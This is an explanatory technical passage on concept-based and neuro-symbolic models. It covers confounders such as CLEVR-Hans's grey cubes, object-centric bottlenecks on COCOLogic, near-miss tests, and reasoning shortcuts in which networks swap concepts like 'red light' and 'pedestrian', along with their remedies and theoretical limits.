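After training, only Merlin selects concepts, and its selection serves as the explanation.

Suppose Arthur predicts class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3 whenever it receives a large grey cube. Morgana can select such a cube in a class 2 scene and cause an error, so Arthur must learn to require the large cylinder too. But Morgana can select only concepts that occur in the scene. The rule "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" is correct for every confounded training scene, so Arthur cannot learn from any selection that grey is unnecessary.

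The results fit this explanation. Turan and colleagues added clean scenes, in which grey no longer indicates the class, to the training data in different proportions. They compared their system with a bottleneck model that had the same concepts and a nonlinear label predictor, but no game. The gap is accuracy on confounded validation scenes minus accuracy on clean test scenes, in percentage points.

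| Clean scenes in training | Without the game: test accuracy (%) | Gap | With the game: test accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.04 | 3.66 | 94.21 | 5.23 |
| 1% | 94.84 | 4.26 | 97.11 | 2.26 |
| 5% | 96.13 | 2.28 | 98.88 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 98.09 | 1.06 | 98.82 | 0.55 |

Turan and colleagues claim the highest test accuracy in every setting, but the model without the game was slightly more accurate when the training data had no clean scenes. On CLEVR-Hans7, the game did raise accuracy in that setting, from 90.69% to 92.23%, although a gap of 6.15 points remained. The game helped most once the training data included about a hundred clean scenes. It therefore seems to help a model learn from counterexamples, which someone still has to supply.

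The system's theoretical guarantee does not rule out confounders either. Under certain assumptions, high completeness and soundness imply that Merlin's selection contains information about the class, but in confounded data the color grey does contain such information.

### From a photograph to a list of crops

Photographs rarely come with a table of objects. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) introduces a method (OCB) that builds a substitute from pretrained models. A detector first proposes boxes that may contain an object. The method discards boxes that are very small, cover almost the whole picture, or have a low confidence score. To find boxes that show the same object, it divides the area two boxes share by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 100 pixels each overlap by 80, they cover 120 pixels together, and the ratio is 80/120 ≈ 0.67. When the ratio exceeds 0.5, the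 method drops the box with the lower confidence score. It keeps at most $k$ of the remaining boxes.

The method crops each box into a separate picture. SpLiCE, which expresses CLIP's vector for a picture as a combination of a few words, gives concept scores to each crop and to the whole photograph. The method combines these scores into one list, and a linear layer predicts the class from it.

There are several ways to combine the scores. Take a photograph of a black dog, a brown dog and a white cat, with three concepts:

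| | Dog | Cat | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop 1, black dog | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Crop 2, brown dog | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Crop 3, white cat | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Maximum** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **Sum** | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **Count of non-zero scores** | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum doesn't show how many dogs there are, because the first dog alone would give the same 0.9. The sum partly reflects the number, but 1.5 could also come from three dogs with scores of 0.5 each. The count is correct as long as crops without a dog score zero. If the cat's crop scored 0.05 for "dog", the count would rise to 3, while the sum would hardly change. The method also scores the whole photograph, so a dog recognised there adds one to the count. Another option is to keep both the sum and the count.

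None of these lists shows which animal is black. All three would stay the same if the 0.5 moved from the first dog to the cat. Concatenation keeps this information by writing the rows one after another, here as nine numbers, so a person can trace "black" to the first crop. However, the list gets longer with every box, and the added detail is of little use to the linear layer. If the order of the boxes is arbitrary, there is no reason for "dog" to have a different weight in each position. With equal weights, the layer computes the same score as it would from the sum, so it still cannot distinguish a black dog beside a white cat from a white dog beside a black cat.

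### Ten rules for photographs

To test the method, the researchers created COCOLogic from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Each picture fits the rule for exactly one of ten classes, and the researchers discarded all others.

| Class | Rule | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous Pairs | either a cat or a dog, and either a bicycle or a motorcycle | 36 |
| Pair of Pets | exactly two of cat, dog and bird | 56 |
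| Rural Animal Scene | a cow, horse or sheep, and no person | 2,965 |
| Leash vs Licence | either a dog or a car | 4,188 |
| Animal Meets Traffic | a horse, cow or sheep, and a car, bus or traffic light | 24 |
| Occupied Interior | a couch or chair, and a person | 8,252 |
| Empty Seat | a couch or chair, and no person | 4,954 |
| Odd Ride Out | exactly one of bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus | 3,570 |
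| Personal Transport | a person, and either a bicycle or a car | 279 |
| Breakfast Guests | a bowl, and a dog, cat, horse, cow or sheep | 169 |

"Either" means one but not both, and "exactly two" refers to kinds of animal, so three dogs and a cat count as two. Every rule depends only on which kinds of object are present, so a model could apply it from a perfect list of the objects in the image, without knowing which object has which property. This makes COCOLogic an easier test of object-level representation than CLEVR-Hans, where the model has to find "large" and "cube" in the same row.

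The next table compares results on COCOLogic. The first four come from *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* and the last three from Turan and colleagues.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Image-level bottleneck, linear | 58.84 |
| Image-level bottleneck, linear, with more active concepts | 60.01 |
| OCB with boxes from SAM | 62.42 |
| OCB with boxes from Mask R-CNN | 68.84 |
| ResNet-50, no concepts | 65.80 |
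| Image-level bottleneck, nonlinear | 70.09 |
| Neural Concept Verifier | 75.42 |

Adding object crops raised the linear bottleneck's accuracy by 10 points with Mask R-CNN as the detector, but by less than 4 with SAM. Mask R-CNN was trained on COCO's object labels, which also define the ten classes. SAM is a general-purpose model that divides any picture into segments. Most of the gain therefore depended on a detector trained on the relevant objects, much as the CLEVR-Hans system depended on a pretrained object module. On four other tasks, OCB with Mask R-CNN improved on the image-level bottleneck by 0.5 to 4.9 points.

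On COCOLogic, the nonlinear image-level bottleneck did slightly better than OCB without using any crops, so replacing the linear layer helped at least as much as adding objects. A linear layer cannot express a rule such as "either a dog or a car, but not both". Its score would have to exceed a threshold $t$ for a dog alone ($a > t$) and for a car alone ($b > t$), but not for a picture with neither ($0 \le t$). Then $a + b > t$, so a picture with both would also exceed the threshold.

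Neural Concept Verifier did even better, but the comparison does not show how much its game contributed, because the models also had different inputs. The bottleneck models used SpLiCE's short lists of concepts, while Merlin could choose from CLIP's scores for the entire vocabulary.

The accuracy of OCB also depends on $k$, the maximum number of boxes. The next table shows its accuracy on COCOLogic with Mask R-CNN for different values of $k$.

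| Combination | 1 box | 3 boxes | 7 boxes | 10 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 64.31 | 68.67 | 65.33 | 65.23 |
| Sum | 67.77 | 68.84 | 65.44 | 65.40 |
| Count | 67.42 | 61.97 | 59.82 | 61.34 |
| Sum and count | 67.37 | 61.83 | 60.16 | 61.38 |
| Concatenation | 65.27 | 66.32 | 62.16 | 60.18 |

The 68.84% in the main comparison is the best result from 30 combinations of settings. With seven boxes and the count, OCB was no better than the image-level bottleneck with more active concepts. More boxes usually helped on the other COCO tasks, but here a single false detection can break a rule. For example, if one crop of an empty room gets a score for "person", the image may be classified as Occupied Interior instead of Empty Seat.

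### Near misses

High accuracy on COCOLogic does not prove that a model has learned the rules. In *COCOLogic-V2*, Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026) point out that a bowl alone predicts the class Breakfast Guests. The data set leaves out pictures of a bowl without an animal unless they fit another rule, so the model is trained on fewer counterexamples.

Their new version has ten rules, some of which require counting individual objects, and a picture may satisfy several of them. It also includes near misses, which are pictures that fail a rule by one condition. For example, the rule Signal and Ride requires a traffic light and a bicycle, bus or train. A picture of a bus without a traffic light is a near miss, and is harder to reject than a picture of a kitchen.

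In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on pictures that satisfy a rule and the accuracy on pictures that do not. All figures are percentages.

| Source of concepts | Label predictor | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object labels | nonlinear | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| True object labels | linear | 94.0 | 44.1 |
| Mask R-CNN's own object labels | nonlinear | 92.1 | 48.5 |
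| None (ResNet-50) | – | 86.8 | 40.5 |
| OCB | nonlinear | 86.2 | 31.3 |
| CLIP scores for the whole picture | nonlinear | 86.5 | 27.1 |

OCB accepted more than two thirds of the near misses, whereas guessing would accept half. This suggests that it responds to some relevant objects instead of checking the whole rule. It did only about four points better than a whole-image bottleneck, and worse than a network without concepts. With true object labels, the nonlinear predictor was almost perfect, so the main obstacle for OCB is recognising the objects. The figures for single rules are less certain because some kinds of near miss have only three test pictures.

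Steinmann and colleagues also gave large multimodal models 24 example pictures per rule and asked them to state the rule. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a balanced accuracy of 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.8% and GPT-5.5 68.1%. Claude stated the rules Signal and Ride exactly, but described a related, less precise pattern for a rule that requires exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza. A program that searches for rules reached 89.2% when given the true object labels.

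### Confounders in photographs

The near misses test whether a model has learned a rule, but they cover only the objects named in the rule. The Surf Trip rule, for example, requires equal numbers of people and surfboards, but Steinmann and colleagues note that a model could use the presence of water as a shortcut. Pictures of people carrying surfboards along a street would test this, but the data set has no category for them.

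Neither *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* nor *COCOLogic-V2* plants a known confounder, asks people to find it in the explanations, or corrects a model that relies on it. Their accuracy figures therefore cannot show whether the grey-cube correction would work in photographs. Two other studies from 2026 come closer to such a test, although neither uses a table of objects.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) looks for confounders in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. It traces which concepts inside the network influence the concept for a class, then checks how often they appear with the class in pictures from three data sets. A concept the network relies on but that rarely accompanies the class is probably spurious. The method found such concepts for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird" without human labels for the confounders. It only detects confounders, and correcting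 them would be a separate step.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tests a correction on photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, using whole-image concepts. Retraining two kinds of bottleneck with only bird-related concepts raised worst-group performance by 6 to 13 percentage points. In the paper's new model, deleting the weights of the background concepts without retraining raised accuracy by about 40 points for landbirds on water, but lowered it by 23 points for waterbirds on land and by 53 for waterbirds on water.

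This is probably because water had supplied much of the evidence for "waterbird". Without it, the model classified more birds of both kinds as "landbird", which improved accuracy on one group and reduced it on the other two. In the Pong experiment, the researchers removed the opponent and then retrained the agent, so it could learn to use the ball instead.

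## Red lights and pedestrians: right answers from wrongly assigned concepts

Deleting "water" or "grey" from a model works as intended only if the concept with that name responds to water or to grey things. In CLEVR-Hans, the object module learned "grey" from attribute labels. Many systems have no such labels and must learn their concepts from images, final labels and a set of rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews how this can go wrong, with a self-driving car as its main example.

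The car follows the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". A network turns each camera image into two yes-or-no concepts, and the rule turns these into an action. Suppose the network has learned the two concepts the wrong way round, and the developer later adds the rule "sound the horn for a pedestrian":

| In the street | Learned "red light" | Learned "pedestrian" | Action | Horn |
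|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | go (right) | silent (right) |
| Red light only | 0 | 1 | stop (right) | sounds (wrong) |
| Pedestrian only | 1 | 0 | stop (right) | silent (wrong) |
| Both | 1 | 1 | stop (right) | sounds (right) |

The car stops correctly in all four situations, so testing when it stops cannot reveal the swap, but the horn rule does. Marconato and colleagues describe a more dangerous new rule that lets an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency. With the swapped concepts, the ambulance would wait at red lights and drive on when a pedestrian is in the road.

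If the car only has to stop in either case, swapping the two concepts doesn't harm its driving. The explanation is still false, because a red light is given as the reason when the car has stopped for a pedestrian.

### Why rules do not fix meanings

Researchers call a system neuro-symbolic if it combines a neural network with explicit rules. Many such systems compute the probability of a label $y$ by adding up the probabilities of all combinations of concepts $c$ that lead to it:

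$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,\beta(c)=y} p(c\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\beta$ is the function that applies the rules. Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and treats them as independent. The probability of stopping is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. A network with the concepts swapped gives "red light" 0.2 and "pedestrian" 0.9, and the probability of stopping is again 0.92. The programmer uses the names in the rule as a guide, but they do not affect the calculation. Training only raises the probability of the correct action, so it does not favour either network.

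This problem differs from concept leakage, in which a score carries extra information, because the values can be exactly zero or one and still belong to the wrong concept. It can also occur without a confounder like the grey of the cubes, since a model that swaps the two concepts fits the training data even when the data include every combination of red lights and pedestrians.

Correcting one concept can then make the decision wrong. Suppose the car is waiting at a red light with nobody in the road, and the model has assigned 1 to "pedestrian" and 0 to "red light". A user sees no pedestrian in the image and sets "pedestrian" to 0. Both values are now 0, so the car drives through the red light. Setting "red light" to 1 as well would prevent this.

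Changing the rule is worse. If the developer removes "pedestrian" from the stopping rule because the camera mistakes shop mannequins for people, the car still stops for mannequins but drives through every red light.

### Counting the possible mappings

A reasoning shortcut can be defined through a mapping $\alpha$ that assigns learned concepts to the true concepts $g$. The intended mapping leaves every concept as it is. Any other mapping is a reasoning shortcut if it gives the right label for every combination in the training data:

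$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for all } g \text{ in training}$$

The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings the network can learn that pass this test, minus one for the intended mapping. In the driving example, a very flexible network could map each of the four combinations to any of the four. To pass the test, it must map "neither" to itself, but it can map each of the three combinations that require stopping to any of those three. This gives 3³ = 27 mappings and 26 shortcuts. If each learned concept can depend on only one true concept, the swap is the only shortcut.

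Marconato and colleagues also use a digit-addition task with two training examples. One shows a handwritten 4 and 5 with the label 9, and the other a 3 and 2 with the label 5. The same network reads each digit separately. To get both sums right, it can give the 4 any value from 0 to 9, which determines the value of the 5, and the 3 any value from 0 to 5, which determines the value of the 2. This leaves 10 × 6 = 60 mappings, including one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

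| Training examples | Mappings that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 |
| also 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |
| also 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

The example 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read a 5 correctly, and therefore a 4 as well. If 5 + 3 = 8 had come first, it would also have left six mappings, but it would not have fixed the value of any digit. Together, the two examples remove all the shortcuts.

More data does not always help. The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets the XOR right every time, so even a complete training set cannot rule out this reversal.

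### The rsbench experiments

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks that allow reasoning shortcuts. It includes a program, countrss, that counts the possible mappings before anyone trains a model. For three bits and a complete training set, it finds 6 mappings for "all three are 1" and 24 for XOR. The 6 are the possible orders of the three bits. XOR has four times as many because each order also allows flipping no bits or any two. With a single training example, the count for "all three are 1" rises to 48 or 336, depending on the example's label, and the count for XOR rises to 192. All these counts include the intended mapping.

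In the suite's CLEVR-like task, CLE4EVR, a model must decide whether at least two objects in a scene share both colour and shape. If some combinations never appear together in training, a network can mistake blue cones for red pyramids and vice versa. Two matching objects still match under the wrong names, so the network still answers correctly. In the driving task, SDD-OIA, a model chooses among four actions in computer-generated street scenes with 21 concepts.

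For their main comparison, Bortolotti and colleagues chose one task each from arithmetic, logic and driving. In the arithmetic task, the training pairs contain only even or only odd digits. For logic, they used Kand-Logic instead of CLE4EVR. Its images show flat shapes in different colours, so each object again has both a shape and a colour, and the model must decide whether groups of these objects follow the same pattern.

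The table gives F1 scores for labels and concepts, averaged over ten runs. DeepProbLog uses the sum over concept combinations described above, and Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true.

| Model | Digit sums: label | Concept | Kand-Logic: label | Concept | Driving: label | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
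| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck, some concept labels | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

DeepProbLog predicted the sums almost perfectly but misclassified nearly all the digits. The concept scores in the last two rows are less certain because those models have no concept layer, so the researchers estimated their concepts with TCAV.

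Bortolotti and colleagues then tested the driving models under the ambulance rule. DeepProbLog's label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 0.82 to 0.72. The ordinary network's score fell from 0.93 to 0.47, but this drop is weak evidence about the quality of its concepts because the network has no explicit rule that a developer could replace.

In another experiment, on the XOR of four bits, DeepProbLog predicted 99% of the labels correctly but only 51% of the bits. Bortolotti and colleagues take this as a sign that training prefers neither the intended bits nor their reversal. It is more likely that each run got some bits right and reversed others, because the standard deviation of bit accuracy was only 6 points. If each run had learned either all the intended bits or their complete reversal, bit accuracy would have been near 100% in some runs and near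 0% in others. Reversing any even number of bits preserves the XOR, and six of the eight ways to do so (counting no reversal) reverse exactly two of the four.

### Labels for some concepts

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. In the rsbench comparison, the bottleneck model received 100 labelled examples for the digits (only 3, 4, 8 and 9), 20 for Kand-Logic and about 700 for driving. It had the best concept score in every task, but the models also differ in design, so the table does not isolate the effect of the labels. Its label scores for Kand-Logic and driving were the lowest. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to its linear label predictor, which is too simple for these rules.

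A few labels may also not be enough, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still confuse the others. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination. Marconato and colleagues report that concept labels prevented all shortcuts in CLEVR-like scenes but not in BDD-OIA, the driving task with real dashcam images.

Prototypes need fewer labels. The developer supplies a few labelled images of each concept, and the network represents the concept by the average $\bar z_c$ of their activations. A new image with activations $f(x)$ gets the probability

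$$p(c\mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\|f(x)-\bar z_c\|^2)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(-\|f(x)-\bar z_{c'}\|^2)}$$

An image close to the prototype for 8 is probably an 8. For two digits that add up to 10, nine pairs fit the label, from (1, 9) to (9, 1), and the prototypes favour the pair that matches the images.

In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) tested this with one labelled image per concept, plus altered copies of it. On the even-and-odd addition task, digit accuracy was 96%, compared with 27% for a similar method without prototypes. On small Sudoku boards with handwritten digits, it was 99%, compared with 32%. An earlier prototype method recovered the concepts about as well, so most of the gain probably comes from the prototypes. The new method needs no task-specific loss and cut training time per epoch by up to half.

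These accuracies are not directly comparable with the F1 scores in rsbench, but DeepProbLog's 0.06 on the same kind of task left much room for improvement. Prototypes require images of the same concept to have similar activations. This is easier with handwritten digits than with street scenes, and Marconato and colleagues list BDD-OIA as a failure for prototypes too.

### Several tasks and separate objects

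A second task can rule out mappings that fit the first. In the small addition example, if the training data also include whether the first digit is larger than the second, the 60 mappings drop to 15. Marconato and colleagues recommend adding the product instead, and write that only the intended mapping then remains. In fact four remain, because exchanging 4 and 5 preserves both their sum and their product, as does exchanging 3 and 2. The comparison is still needed to remove the three shortcuts.

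Each added task needs its own labels, and a task that separates the right concepts may be hard to find. The horn rule would separate pedestrians from red lights, but only if the training data recorded when a driver should sound the horn. Marconato and colleagues rate this remedy a success in arithmetic but list no tests of it on the logical or driving tasks.

Processing each object separately requires no concept labels. For the XOR of two bits, a network that receives the whole image has 15 possible shortcuts. If the network processes each bit separately, only one remains, in which it mistakes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0. For ordinary digit addition, this design removes all shortcuts when the training data contains every pair of digits.

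Processing each object separately requires the developer to know where the objects are, which in street scenes means using bounding boxes or a detector that may make mistakes. A network can also isolate a pedestrian perfectly and still use the unit named "red light" for it, because separate processing doesn't determine which unit represents which concept. In Kand-Logic, where each object has several attributes, separate processing wasn't enough to prevent all shortcuts.

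### Models that express uncertainty

When no practical remedy removes every shortcut, a model's probabilities can at least show which concepts are unreliable. A method called bears trains several networks and encourages them to find different solutions. Suppose one network has learned "red light" and "pedestrian" correctly and another has swapped them. For an image of a red light, averaging their outputs gives both concepts a probability of 0.5. Both networks recognise green lights, so the average probability of "green light" stays high when one appears.

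The average has to preserve the link between the concepts. If the model treated them as independent, it would give "neither" a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and so a 25% chance that the car may go, even though the two networks agree that it must stop. Averaging complete combinations of concepts avoids this error.

Small ensembles of 5 to 10 networks were enough in the experiments that Marconato and colleagues review, but this still multiplies the compute needed for training. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model, and its confidence reflected its accuracy at least as well as that of bears. Neither method removes the shortcuts, but a person can use either to decide which concepts to label first. This achieved more with fewer labels than choosing by the uncertainty of a single network. Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, since they may all have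 learned the same shortcut.

### What the theory guarantees

Researchers call concepts identifiable if the data and rules leave only one possible meaning for each. A theorem from 2025 shows that if the count of shortcuts is zero, every model that fits the labels perfectly has learned the intended concepts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, images that show all the concepts clearly, and rules that give exactly one label for each combination of concepts. It also assumes that a model cannot become more certain of a label by spreading probability across concept combinations that lead to different labels. DeepProbLog meets this last condition.

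A developer can run a program such as countrss before training to check for shortcuts. If it finds one, high label accuracy alone will not show that the concepts are right. Countrss works for every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA, the one with real photographs.

An impossibility result from 2024 shows that a network can make no errors on the labels while its concept loss is arbitrarily large, if the labels usually leave more than one combination of concepts possible, as "stop" does. For example, if an image shows only a red light, the network might give the correct combination a probability of 0.0001 and the swapped one the rest. Both lead to "stop", so the label loss is 0, but the concept loss is $-\ln 0.0001 \approx 9.2$. The concept loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct combination approaches zero.

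The result means that no label score can guarantee correct concepts without further assumptions. It does not predict that training will produce such a network, and "arbitrarily large" refers to the logarithmic loss, since the share of wrong concepts cannot exceed 100%. Processing objects separately can supply such an assumption. When the same network reads two digits, concept error is at most proportional to the square root of label error, provided the rules give a different label to each pair of identical digits, as addition does for 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Reducing label error from 4% to 1% would then halve this upper limit on concept error.

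The guarantees are harder to obtain when the model also learns its rules, as a concept bottleneck does. Wrong concepts and wrong rules can then compensate for each other. Marconato and colleagues report that even when a model learns accurate concepts from labels, its rules may still be wrong.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Once a shortcut has been found, a computer can easily verify it by applying the rules. To show that none exists, it has to exclude every alternative, and the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the task. The 21 driving concepts alone have about 5 × 10¹⁹ possible orders. Some checks can still be practical because solvers can rule out many mappings at once, but a fast general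 test is unlikely to exist. Counting the shortcuts and finding the smallest set of extra rules that removes them are also hard in general.

Takemura and colleagues provide a solver-based check and a repair procedure. In one example, four network outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3. Each output must have a different value, the first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight mappings satisfy these rules. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two (the paper says four), and then fixing the first as 0 leaves only the intended one. Two labels thus settle the meaning of all four outputs. In favourable cases like this, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible mappings, but in the worst case a person has to label every output whose meaning is still open.
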